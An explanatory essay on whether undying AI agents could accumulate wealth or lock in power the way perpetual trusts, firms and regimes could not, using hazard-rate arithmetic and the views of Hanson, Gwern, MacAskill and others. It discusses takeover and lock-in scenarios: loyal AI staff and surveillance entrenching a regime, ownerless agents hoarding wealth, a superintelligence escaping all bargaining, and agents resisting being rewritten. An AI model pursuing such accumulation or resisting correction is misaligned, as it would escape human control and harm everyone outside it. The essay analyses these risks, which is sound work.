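# Would the limits on long-lived human institutions also limit undying AI agents?

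## What the historical record is taken to show

A perpetual institution is a human institution that has no fixed end and outlives its members, such as a trust, church, corporation, foundation or ruling family. An undying AI agent is an AI system that pursues aims over time and has no natural lifespan. Its behaviour depends on its weights (the numbers that training produces), its memory and its instructions. An operator can store all three and run them again on new machines.

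A long-lived institution or an undying AI agent could in principle leave money to compound for centuries, which no single person can do. From 1936 the New York lawyer Jonathan Holdeen put $2.8 million into trusts with terms of 500 and 1,000 years. In 1977 an economist warned a Pennsylvania court that the trusts would grow until "They would absolutely own the world", a line that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Let Us Give To Future*. The trusts survived the litigation but ended up paying out every year instead of accumulating.

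Institutions that need not die have existed for centuries, but none has come to own the world. Some people conclude that freedom from death is not enough to out-accumulate everyone else, so undying AI agents would not do so either.

We can reason from institutions to AI agents only if whatever stopped the institutions would also stop the agents. In a 2026 conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why greedy titans of industry would not go on existing in an automated economy. Imas answered that historically such people had built libraries. Patel replied that they did so because they die. If Patel is right, the historical record is about mortal owners and their heirs, and we can learn rather little from it about an owner that does not die.

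### Perpetual succession and the four kinds of undying agent

Most of these bodies rely on a legal device called perpetual succession. A corporation is a legal person that can own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. When a shareholder dies, the heirs take the shares, and when a director dies, someone else fills the seat, but the corporation still owns its land and bank accounts. A trust provides similar continuity. A trustee holds the property and must manage it for the beneficiaries on the founder's terms, and if the trustee dies, another takes over.

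Charities could long use this device without a time limit, but private family trusts in the common-law countries mostly could not until a number of American states changed their rules. By 2011 trusts lasting a thousand years or for ever had become fashionable among American bankers and estate planners, according to *From Here to Eternity* (2011), a law article hostile to such trusts. Hirsch and Wang (1992) open their study of the "dead hand", the hold that the dead keep on property, with Adam Smith's remark that power over one's property after death is nothing compared with "an extension of this power to the end of the world". Perpetual succession removes only the scheduled end, though, and a perpetual corporation can still go bankrupt.

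"Undying AI agent" can mean four things, and the record bears on each of them differently.

An undying AI agent may be a tool of a human-owned firm, such as a trading system that runs for decades inside a bank. The system does not die, but its gains belong to the bank's shareholders, who spend, sell, quarrel, and eventually die and leave their shares to their children. The history of firms therefore applies almost unchanged to this case.

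An undying AI agent may be the executor of a dead person's wishes, taking the place of trustees in managing a fortune according to its founder's instructions. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, note that it may be much easier to get AI agents to commit to a policy than to get people to do so. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, go much further, arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technologically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of someone's values and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for millions of years. Their claim about feasibility doesn't settle whether such an institution would grow rich.

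An AI system could also be the sole manager of a legal shell, making every decision for a company or trust that exists on paper. The shell would have no human manager who might steal or lose interest, but it would have a registered address, and a government could tax or dissolve it.

The last case is the ownerless AI agent, which no person or firm owns, controls or answers for. *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a step towards one. A programmer combines a successful machine investor with a fund modelled on a decentralised autonomous organisation, which runs on software rules instead of managers. Savers send in money and get more back some years later, with no human involved in between. Such a fund might beat Wall Street partly because it has no managers to pay. The fund has no controller, but its savers still have a claim on the money, whereas a fully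 ownerless agent would keep what it earned.

### What stopped the human institutions

Several of the examples below come from a long comment by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern on *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, a post on the forum LessWrong about investing for the very distant future.

- Succession and agency cost. Control passes to people who may be less able than the founder, or who have aims of their own. Agency cost is what the founder or owner loses through those aims. The trustees of Wellington R. Burt's estate turned the equivalent of about $400 million into about $100 million over nearly a century of American growth. Gwern's figures do not show how much of that was self-interest and how much plain bad investing.
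- Goal drift. An institution gradually comes to pursue something other than what its founder set it up for. Conservative critics say this of the Ford Foundation, and Philanthropy Roundtable's *You Can’t Take It With You* reports that many donors favour charities of limited life for fear of such a capture.
- Division among heirs. Burt's heirs finally split the $100 million after 92 years, as a headline in Gwern's *‘perpetuities’ directory* has it.
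- Competition and obsolescence. A very small part of the economy of a hundred years ago accounts for most of the value created now, Patel points out, so a family that missed those few firms would have stagnated. Index funds, which buy a slice of everything, did not yet exist.
- Expropriation and legal limits. The Catholic Church held something like a quarter of England, on Gwern's figure, before the Crown took its property.
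- Spending. American law requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year.
- War and disaster. Some Buddhist monasteries in Japan grew into military powers, and the warlord Oda Nobunaga destroyed them.

Finnveden and colleagues, who focus more on the stability of institutions than on their wealth, list past causes of instability. Their list partly overlaps with the previous one and likewise has ageing and death as one of several causes, which also include foreign intervention and changes in technology or society that favour new values.

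These limits do different kinds of damage. Spending and agency costs reduce the return every year, while war and seizure can suddenly take everything. Division leaves the total wealth intact but spreads it among more owners. Goal drift may not reduce wealth at all. A foundation that now funds causes its founder detested has failed the founder, yet it may be richer than ever. Drift affects whether one body could come to own most of the world only if the new aims lead it to spend more or save less well.

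### The arithmetic of growing faster than everyone else

A fund's wealth grows at its rate of return, minus the fraction it spends each year, minus its routine losses to taxes, fees and bad investments. Its share of the economy grows only if what is left exceeds the growth of the economy itself:

growth of share ≈ return − spending − losses − economic growth

A fund that earns 5% a year, spends 2% and loses 1% grows at 2%, so its wealth doubles about every 35 years. If the economy also grows at 2%, the fund's share of it stays the same.

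Even a fund that does better than this needs a long time. If it starts with a millionth of the world's wealth and outgrows the economy by one percentage point every year, it will take about 1,300 years to own half of it. Most trusts and firms are much younger than that, so part of the historical record is what we should expect even if nothing had ever gone wrong.

The hazard rate is the chance per year that an entity is destroyed or loses its wealth, given that it has survived so far. If a disaster wipes out the whole fund, expected wealth (the average over all possible outcomes, counting ruin as zero) grows at the fund's net return minus the hazard rate. The growth rate of the fund's expected share of the economy is reduced by the same amount. If the fund that earns 5% and only keeps pace with the economy also faces a hazard rate of 0.5% a year, its share stays constant for as long as it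 survives, but its expected share shrinks by 0.5% a year.

Hanson's best-known example leaves most of this out. He pointed out that a 2% annual return over 12,000 years multiplies wealth by about 10^103. Even with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the money reaches anyone, the expected multiple is 10^100. He was needling people who say they care about distant generations but don't rush to invest for them, not predicting that a fund would own the world.

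One commenter on LessWrong understandably called the calculation a "Dirty Math Trick", because the growth compounds for 12,000 years but the risk enters only once, as a single factor of a thousand. Spread evenly over the period, that factor is a hazard of about 0.06% a year. The result depends heavily on the hazard rate. By the commenter's own figures, the money has about a 30% chance of lasting the full 12,000 years at a hazard of 0.01% a year, and about a 4 in 10^53 chance at 1% a year.

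Gwern estimated an even higher hazard. Citing an estimate that 99% of businesses and organisations die within a century, Gwern raised the 1% survival rate to the power of 120, for 120 centuries, and got a survival chance of 10^-240. Multiplying that by Hanson's 10^103 gives an expected value of about 10^-137 dollars for a dollar invested today.

A mortality of 99% per century is equivalent to a constant hazard of about 4.6% a year, roughly eighty times what Hanson's one-in-a-thousand figure implies. A 2% return is too low to offset it. An AI agent need not face the same hazard, however, so the table keeps Hanson's return and removes part of Gwern's hazard to show how large a reduction would be needed.

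| Part of the hazard removed | Hazard per year | Chance of lasting a century | Expected multiple after 12,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 1% | 10^-137 |
| 50% | 2.3% | 10% | 10^-17 |
| 57% | 2.0% | 14% | about 1 |
| 80% | 0.9% | 40% | 10^55 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 63% | 10^79 |

Expected wealth shrinks unless more than about 57% of the hazard is removed, so an AI agent that is only somewhat sturdier than a firm would still lose wealth on average. If human frailty accounts for half of organisational failures, removing it leaves a fund whose expected wealth still shrinks, but if it accounts for four-fifths, expected wealth grows rapidly. Maintaining a share of a growing economy is harder still. A fund whose net return exceeds economic growth by one percentage point would need to remove about 78% of Gwern's hazard to keep its expected share from falling.

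The table uses a constant hazard, but Gwern doubts that the hazard stays the same as a fund grows. In Gwern's view, fortunes that grow too big attract predators and become corrupt, and anything as rich as a country faces the same risks as a country. If the hazard rises with size, expected growth stops once the yearly chance of ruin equals the yearly return. A small trust could then compound for generations without ever coming close to owning the world. This would fit the historical record even if the deaths of the people in charge played no role.

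### Expected wealth and typical wealth

Another participant in the thread replied that Gwern's premises could not support so strong a conclusion. The participant argued that nobody knows the true hazard rate, and that it may vary greatly across possible futures. Expropriation risks had fallen in advanced societies, and they could fall much further under a stable world government or an automated legal system built for stability. Futures with low losses would then contribute a disproportionate share of the expected value.

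Suppose, for example, that there are 999 chances in 1,000 that the hazard is Gwern's 4.6% and one chance in 1,000 that it is 0.01%. The high-hazard case adds almost nothing to the expected value. The low-hazard case adds its probability of 1 in 1,000, times a 30% chance of survival, times 10^103, or roughly 10^99 to 10^100. The expected value is therefore close to Hanson's googol, even though the money has only about 3 chances in 10,000 of surviving at all.

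The average outcome can be far higher than the typical one because a fund cannot fall below zero but can grow almost without limit on paper, so one rare success can outweigh many failures. The same effect appears when economists value the distant future under uncertain interest rates. According to the Santa Fe Institute, John Geanakoplos and Doyne Farmer found that something 500 years away could be worth a million times more if rates fluctuate than if they stay constant.

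Gwern replied that it is even easier to describe futures in which the risk spikes. This fails as a point about averages, because extra ways of reaching zero do not cancel one way of reaching 10^103. Another commenter made a stronger objection, that "easy to describe" is not the same as likely. An average that depends on a very small probability is a poor guide to what will happen, and Gwern warned against such "Pascalian wagers" in the same exchange. Others in the thread doubted that any economy could grow by a hundred orders of magnitude. If it could not, the enormous payoff that makes the average so high does not exist.

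The rejoinder is weaker than it looks on the question of who ends up owning the world. A fund's share of the world's wealth cannot exceed 100%, even though its wealth may have no obvious ceiling. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a safe future can therefore add at most a thousandth to the fund's expected share, however long it compounds. The answer depends on how probable low hazard rates are for AI agents, and averaging cannot replace an estimate of that probability.

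The record is also a smaller sample than it appears. Gwern pointed to the waqfs, the perpetual charitable endowments of the Islamic world, which must have numbered many thousands and of which very few survive. Trammell answered that their failures were not independent. If a region has a 0.5% chance each year of a conquest that destroys all its endowments, each endowment has about a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years, but even a billion of them would survive or fail together. Someone who counted a billion failures would conclude that survival was nearly impossible, even though the yearly hazard was quite low. Gwern did not see the relevance, since the failure of all the waqfs would still be a valid observation about how durable waqfs are. That is true, but Trammell is right that a billion failures from one conquest provide little more evidence about the hazard rate than a single failure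 does.

Dependence between failures matters again when there are many AI agents. The typical agent may well fail eventually, as the typical firm does. But Patel argues that if even a couple of agents were bent on accumulation, their part of the economy would outgrow the rest. On that argument, the relevant hazard is that of the best-protected agents, not the average.

### A huge fund in a huge economy

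Even an institution that survives may end up unimportant. The economist Tyler Cowen, discussing the Holdeen trusts in *The magic of compound interest?*, noted that the interest rate may or may not exceed the rate of economic growth in the long run. A thousand-year trust could be enormous in the 29th century and still be small or middling relative to the economy. At 3% a year, Holdeen's $2.8 million would grow to about $19 quintillion after a thousand years, but if the economy also grew at 3%, the trust's share of it would be the same as at the start.

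Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Philadelphia and Boston in 1790, to grow for two centuries with one payout along the way. By 1990 the Philadelphia fund had reached $2.3 million and the Boston fund $5 million, a return of around 2% a year after inflation. The American economy grew considerably faster over the same period, so both funds shrank relative to it.

Cowen added that if the risk of catastrophe is significant, long-term savers earn a premium for bearing it, so their money compounds faster in the futures where the world survives, and they might come to rule it. Hanson replied to the first part that investment returns have consistently exceeded growth. This doesn't fully answer the point, because returns in such comparisons are measured before the investor spends any of them, and often before tax. A fund grows faster than the economy only when the gap between returns and growth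 is larger than everything the fund pays out or loses.

The gap would also change as the fund grew. Hanson himself expects interest rates to fall once such funds hold a large part of the world's savings. Trammell and Patel think the same mechanism worked in the past, for a reason unrelated to death. When there are more machines but the same number of workers to use them, each machine earns less and wages rise. Trammell and Patel expect this limit to fail once AI and robots can replace labour altogether, because the extra machines would no longer need anyone to run them.

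## The view that human mortality set the limits and AI removes them

Patel's answer to Imas, that the titans of industry built libraries because they die, is a short version of an argument that others have made in more detail. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill writes that people who wanted to control the future have been frustrated because they die, can't precisely determine the values of the next generation, and can't set up institutions that will reliably pursue their goals afterwards. New technology could remove all of these limits, and history's constant upheaval would then be a poor guide to the future. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, whose ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot.

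### Four causes of instability in states

Finnveden and colleagues make the most detailed case. They discuss four overlapping reasons why the governments of sovereign states have not lasted, and they don't claim the list is complete. They aim to show that past instability is not strong evidence that stability will be impossible.

The most obvious cause is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies invaded. Outsiders can also change a state without invading it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. None of this could happen under a world government. Finnveden and colleagues add that a world government has only recently become technologically feasible, so the lack of one so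 far is weak evidence that none will ever exist.

Ageing and death change who is in charge. A new leader may disagree with the old one, and in a democracy each generation of voters replaces the last. Medicine might one day stop human ageing, but the argument does not depend on this, because AI systems do not age. If an institution keeps copies of them in many places, accidents and assassins do not threaten them either.

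New technology can favour new values. Farming brought people into larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Such shocks would stop once a civilisation had invented everything important. Finnveden and colleagues think these shocks could stop mattering long before then, because a coalition that already dominates and can produce as many loyal AI workers as it likes would not lose its lead to a faction whose values happened to suit a new invention.

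The remaining cause is internal rebellion. Some rebellions succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. AI systems that ran the army and the administration, and shared the regime's goals, would not do this. Other rebellions succeed against forces that stay loyal, but they would fail if the regime were powerful enough relative to the rebels. Finnveden and colleagues also argue that a rich institution could afford to have an AI system watch every person. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and they expect the price to fall.

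Only one of the four causes is strictly mortality. AI helps with the other three by replacing staff who have aims of their own or by helping one power dominate the rest. The evidence about dictators shows how much this distinction matters.

### How much did succession matter?

The economist Bryan Caplan holds that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. In book chapter extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began to move towards a market economy. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises Caplan's general claim that past totalitarian regimes ended either in military defeat or because new leaders made them less totalitarian.

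One explanation for why the successor would be milder, from the discussion in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, is that a ruthless dictator removes anyone ruthless enough to be a rival, so nobody like him is left when he dies. North Korea may be an exception because a father can trust a son and train him. Another participant doubted that family succession selects well for effective brutality.

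Caplan also thinks succession and foreign influence reinforce each other. A totalitarian state that wants to keep up with freer rivals has to let its future leaders see how those rivals live, which demoralises them. He therefore especially fears technology that solves the succession problem and movement towards world government.

Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, report Caplan's estimate that an immortal Stalin would have had an 80% chance of still ruling Russia. Their guest Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed. He had fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how factors such as age change the chance of an event, to a database of political leaders. When he modelled authoritarian rulers who did not age, their average time in power rose by only four years, from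 about 12 to about 16. He said that relatively few dictators die at home in bed, and that most are brought down by the dangerous people around them.

The two estimates are far apart. Stalin died in 1953, so an 80% chance of ruling until 2018 implies a risk of losing power of about 0.3% a year. If he had faced the same risk as an average unageing dictator, who stays in power for about 16 years, his chance would have been under 2%. Some of this gap arises because the average includes all dictators. In Sandberg's data, a new ruler's risk of losing power is high at first and falls as he gets rid of his competitors. Stalin and Mao had survived that period and died in office, so ageing mattered for them. We can therefore infer little from an average over all dictators about the few who might have ruled for centuries.

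Caplan and Sandberg also study different things. Sandberg measures how long a ruler keeps power, while Caplan considers what the regime does under a successor. Ageing could add very little to the average ruler's risk of losing office and still be the main reason regimes changed ideology. If Caplan is right, mortality explains a lot of goal drift in states. But drift alone need not shrink a fortune, so his evidence bears mainly on whether a founder's wishes would survive.

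Sandberg's figures imply that mortality explains rather little of the record of survival. If we simplify by assuming a constant hazard, rulers who last 12 years on average face a hazard of 1/12, or 8.3% a year. Without ageing they would last 16 years on average, so the hazard would be 1/16, or 6.3%. Ageing therefore accounts for 1/48, or about 2.1% a year, which is a quarter of the total. If ageing made up the same share of the risk to a long-term fund, removing it would cut that risk by 25%, well short of the 57% cut in Gwern's hazard that a fund earning 2% would need to break even.

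This objection is weaker than it seems, because hazards add up. Removing only ageing raises the average reign from 12 years to 16, while removing everything except ageing raises it to 48. If we remove all the hazards, nothing in the model ends the reign. AI staff who shared the ruler's aims would replace most of the insiders who, on Sandberg's account, bring dictators down, leaving ageing as the main risk. So his result counts against the claim that death alone set the limits, but it fits quite well with the broader claim that human staff did.

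The four-year figure is less secure for two reasons. First, Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, found that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. This could be because dictators live longer or because they have become better at holding on to power. In the second case, ageing now makes up a larger share of their risk of losing power than it used to. Second, Rush argued in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* that a succession crisis influences a dictator's rule long before it arrives, because everyone expects it. A model that removes only the effect of age cannot fully capture this influence. Rivals who know that the ruler will never die might give up, or they might strike sooner because they see no point in waiting.

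### Copies, designed heirs and fixed preferences

MacAskill's example combines the two risks. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or to train an AI that closely imitated him, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Forethought argues that such a regime could persist indefinitely without outside interference.

Finnveden and colleagues notice a weakness in the example when they discuss emulations of human brains. People's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could end up in conflict, each pursuing its own happiness. In a government staffed by copies of Stalin, many of the copies would want to be in charge. Finnveden and colleagues therefore expect newly designed AI systems, whose goals need not refer to themselves, to be more reliable staff than copied humans.

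A founder who did not want to live for ever could design successors instead. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their biological children's preferences too. A dictator would not need to spy on people designed never to rebel. Science is often said to progress as older scientists die and newer ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that could design the next one might end that progress, even in a free society, by passing on its own opinions.

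MacAskill's other mechanism is self-modification. A religious zealot might choose to make his faith immune to any future evidence, or a political extremist might make his loyalty to a party irrevocable. Either could also make himself want to keep the new preference, which could protect it from later change.

MacAskill is mostly interested in how values persist, but these mechanisms apply to wealth too. Heirs designed to save would not want to divide or spend an estate. An owner who lived forever might still tire of accumulating wealth and start giving it away, but he could prevent that in advance by modifying himself.

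A regime would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. Suppose each stage carries a 5% chance of failure. The regime would then have about a 60% chance of completing ten stages, which total 10,230 years. If it faced the same 5% risk in every decade instead, its chance of lasting that long would be about 2 in 10^23.

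The whole effect comes from a hazard that keeps falling, whereas Gwern expected a fortune's hazard to rise with its size. A government can plausibly lower its own hazard because it controls the police and the army, but a fund normally controls neither.

### Are corporations a fair comparison?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky separately objects to reasoning from institutions, on grounds that do not depend on death. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* responds to people who treat a corporation as a kind of superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human.

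A corporation is made of humans, which limits what it can do. It does very well on work that many people can share, so Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could. But in 2010, a company the size of Microsoft would probably not have played the board game Go much better than its best employee. A corporation also thinks no faster than its members, since adding people does not speed up a chain of thought in which each step depends on the last. It also can't do much to improve its members' minds.

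A corporation's members also have interests of their own. If a company assassinated a rival's chief executive, the people who took the greatest legal risks would not receive all of the benefit. Every corporation also operates among governments, trading partners, the public and other corporations of equal size, all made up of people just as quick and clever as its own.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with a "paperclip maximizer", an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to turn everything into paperclips. It could improve its own algorithms, think much faster than people, and run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. Depending on how much its early efforts to increase its intelligence achieved, it might get so far ahead that it no longer had to bargain with anyone.

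Predicting a new case from a group of old ones, called a comparison class, is sound only if the same causes affect both. Human mortality tables predict a newborn's lifespan because the child will face much the same diseases and accidents as earlier people. The tables would be useless for a tortoise, even though tortoises also die.

Arbital warns of two mistakes in reasoning by analogy. The noncentral fallacy puts something into a category on a technicality and then treats it as a typical member. In "reference class tennis", each side picks the class that gives the answer it wants, without showing why that class is the right one. Arbital adds that an analogy fails only to the extent that the differences between the things compared matter to the question at hand.

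Only some of Yudkowsky's disanalogies matter for the question of accumulated wealth. Theft by trustees depends on trustees having aims of their own, so a history of such thefts predicts little about an agent without human staff. But the Crown's seizure of Church land did not depend on how fast bishops could think. The disanalogies are strongest for an ownerless superintelligence with a long lead over everyone else. They are much weaker for one capable AI agent among thousands, which would act among equals as corporations do.

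If trusts and companies are the wrong comparison for AI agents, their failure to own the world is no longer evidence that the agents would fail, but we still need a reason to think the agents would succeed.

### From dominant states to competing investors

Finnveden and colleagues argue that very stable institutions would be feasible, but say little about how likely anyone is to build them. They consider their arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid, but are less certain that AI systems could be given the right goals and would keep them. They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts for millions of years on Earth, partly because it could accept complete stagnation. Setting aside the possibility of meeting aliens, they think a society lasting trillions of years is more likely than not to be feasible, and say that its feasibility deserves a probability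 of at least 20%.

Their longest spans also require a "dominant institution", meaning one that has uncontested military and economic power and can produce any number of reliably loyal AI systems. MacAskill relaxes this condition. A single country could use AI to entrench its constitution within its own borders, and two countries could bind themselves with a treaty that AI systems enforce. Both cases still concern powers that, unlike most investors, command armed force.

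| Cause of instability | What would remove it | What an AI investor without dominance would face |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | A world government or something close to it | Governments and rivals outside its control |
| Ageing and death | AI systems in place of human leaders, with copies in several places | No natural death |
| Technology that favours new values | Technological maturity, or a lead that no invention could overturn | Competitors free to adopt better technology, including better AI |
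| Internal rebellion | AI staff who share the institution's goals, and a large gap in power | Few disloyal staff if alignment works, but still attacks from outside |

An AI agent's freedom from natural death requires none of the special assumptions, but it doesn't protect the agent's property. An agent that keeps copies of its weights on several continents still can't keep spare copies of its land or shares. If a court froze its accounts, all the copies would survive, but none could spend the money.

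The assumption about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that their makers intend) is harder to apply to an investor in a competitive market, because it partly depends on the institution being dominant. Finnveden and colleagues think that solving a fairly simple version of the problem would be enough, since a dominant institution could ban unaligned AI systems and would not have to compete with them. It could then use slow and expensive methods to check its own systems. An investor would have to pay for those checks out of its returns. If its wealth would otherwise outgrow the economy by one percentage point a year, and the checks cost 1% of that wealth a year, its share of the economy would not grow at all. Stagnation makes stability much easier for a dominant institution, but it would be even worse than paying for the checks for an investor whose rivals kept growing.

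Finnveden and colleagues expect that if alignment fails, misaligned AI systems would probably end up ruling the world, and they do not examine whether institutions could be stable after that. An ownerless AI agent could accumulate wealth without sharing any human's goals, but it would still need its copies and subordinates to share its own goals, so it would face a version of the alignment problem.

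Hanson replied in 2022 to MacAskill's earlier writing on lock-in. Even if MacAskill is right, an agent can persist without accumulating more. One of MacAskill's routes to a stable future without a single ruler is a world in which defending territory is much easier than attacking it. If this held between star systems, whoever received them at the start could keep them indefinitely. An agent that began with 1% of them, and neither bought nor sold any, would still have 1% a million years later.

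## The view that undying organisations still decay and lose to rivals

For MacAskill's worry to come true, an undying power must keep its values and overcome its rivals. Hanson doubts that immortality helps much with either. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, he adds, but its values often change and it "consistently rots".

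Hanson finds it easy to imagine a world of competing immortals. He notes that, until recently, people thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria certainly compete. If no competitor dies of old age, immortality gives none of them an advantage. Hanson thinks only one scenario in the book comes close to producing a permanent takeover. In this "foom" scenario, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a single AI agent quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity combined. Hanson has long been sceptical of it.

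Some of Hanson's examples support his view better than others. Anyone who accepts Caplan's account of succession would say that firms and nations change their values because their members die or leave, and that AI agents would not have this problem. Individual people are a better example for Hanson, because they change their values within a single lifetime. Software has no mortal parts, but it changes mostly because people rewrite it for new purposes, so it is little evidence about an AI agent that could refuse to be rewritten.

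Competition among immortals would stop any one of them from owning the world, but immortals as a group could still own it. Hanson himself distinguishes a second process in MacAskill's book, in which competition gradually makes the "fittest" values the most common. If Patel is right that agents that aim to accumulate wealth would outgrow the rest, such agents could together end up with most of the world's wealth even if individual ones kept failing.

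### Why software and organisations rot

Hanson hypothesises that a system which adapts to one context tends to become more fragile and harder to adapt to the next. In *Why Does Software Rot?* he explains this by dividing a system into content and architecture. Content is whatever people can add or change without changing the rest, and architecture is everything else. In an online shop, for example, the list of products is content, but the assumption that every customer pays in dollars may be architecture. As programmers write more code for refunds, taxes and discounts that relies on this assumption, they will have more to redo if the shop starts to accept euros.

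Suppose the first major change to a program costs $100,000 and each later one costs 10% more than the one before. The 26th change will cost about $1.08 million. If a new program costs $1 million, replacing the old one is cheaper than making that change. Replacement probably makes sense even earlier, because changes to the new program would be cheap again.

Hanson was answering the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, who thinks old software usually becomes more flexible. Linux began as a way to run Unix on early PCs, and it now runs much of the internet and underlies Android phones. Lemire suspects young programmers start from scratch partly because writing code is more fun than reading it. Hanson replies that systems like Linux last because their core architecture suits a stable problem. He says that when a new problem needs a different architecture, people mostly have to start again, and that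 this happens too often to be explained by youthful arrogance.

This reply is plausible but hard to test, because we usually find out whether an architecture suited its environment by seeing whether the system lasted. Lemire's remarks about Oracle's database software matter more for the question of wealth. Oracle did not originally build the software to run on thousands of cloud servers, so some companies are switching to newer products even though Oracle's has not got worse.

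Hanson thinks that firms, empires and legal systems age in much the same way, because their parts depend on each other too closely for anyone to replace them one at a time. He was still defending the view about software in the podcast episode *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025). But he allows at least one exception, generalist species, which can live in many environments and have kept their ability to adapt for eons. His best guess is that preventing rot in these species has required large, continual sacrifices over their evolution. If an AI agent could do the same, the sacrifices would reduce its returns.

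The weights of a finished AI model do not decay, but an agent that never updates them risks falling behind as the world changes. An agent that keeps retraining itself is exposed to Hanson's problem. Unlike a firm, it can remedy this by going back to an earlier saved copy, though it then loses whatever it has learned since.

Long experience might make up for some of this, but there is little sign of that yet. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a test in which AI models repeatedly play a complex board game. As of July 2026, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that the models learned from their mistakes.

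### How long listed companies last

If organisations decay, older ones should fail more often than younger ones. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues tested this in *The mortality of companies* (2015), using data on more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They treated a company as born when it first reported sales in a large financial database and as dead when it stopped reporting them.

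About a quarter of the companies still existed when the data ended. Leaving them out would make lifespans look too short, so Daepp and colleagues used survival analysis, which counts each of them as having lasted at least as long as they appear in the records. This raised their estimates of the half-life, the time it takes for half of the companies to disappear, from about 7 years to between 10 and 12. At that rate, roughly 6–7% of the remaining companies disappear each year.

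A company's chance of disappearing in a given year, called its hazard rate, barely depended on its age in any business sector. The rate was slightly lower in companies' first few years, perhaps because they had just raised money from investors. This is a problem for Hanson's view, because if companies become rigid as they accumulate rules and stale relationships, the rate should rise with age. A constant rate looks more like the effect of competition and outside shocks that hit companies of all ages.

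The study does not rule out decay, though. It measures age from a company's first appearance in the database, so some companies were already decades old at their recorded birth. The average hazard can also hide ageing. Frail companies tend to disappear first, which leaves a sturdier group and lowers the average. If each surviving company were becoming frailer at the same time, the two effects could roughly cancel out.

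Even if companies' risk of dying stays constant as they age, nearly all of them eventually die. Using a rounded rate of 10% a year, Daepp and colleagues calculate that 4,500 out of 100 million companies would last a century and none would last two. Some companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for several centuries, so the rate can't apply to every company. The oldest was reputedly the Japanese firm Kongo Gumi, which dated from 578 and went into liquidation in 2006.

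The effect of these "deaths" on wealth is less clear. Mergers and acquisitions make up 45.1% of them, while bankruptcy and liquidation together make up only 8%. When one company buys another, the acquired company's shareholders receive cash or shares in the buyer, so they may lose nothing.

If 7% of companies disappear each year and 8% of those disappearances are bankruptcies or liquidations, the hazard of outright failure is only about 0.6% a year. Another 43% of disappearances are classed as "unlisted" or "other", and some of these may be failures too. If they all were, the hazard would be about 3.6%, compared with Gwern's figure of 4.6%. A fund that earns 2% a year breaks even at a hazard of about 2%, which lies between the low and high estimates, so we can't tell from these data whether such a fund's expected wealth would grow or shrink if it failed as often as listed companies do.

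### Stored, running and competitive

AI models lose their place much faster than companies do. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmark tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 overtook it. That was the first of 17 changes of leader by June 2026. After GPT-4, the median leader lasted about seven weeks, and the longest-lasting, OpenAI's o1, held the lead for 98 days. Some gaps between models were within the margin of error, so counting only changes outside that margin would give somewhat longer leads.

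The companies kept the lead for longer than their models did. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, and by replacing it with o1, OpenAI stayed ahead for a total of 194 days in a row.

Companies also withdraw older models from service. Anthropic lists retirement dates on its *Model deprecations* page and promises customers at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI publishes a similar schedule, and the tracking site endoflife.date lists both release and shutdown dates. The models below all have service lives of one to two years.

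| Model | Released | Retirement date | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |

A retired model can still be preserved. Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It still retires models from public use because the cost and complexity of offering them grow roughly in proportion to their number.

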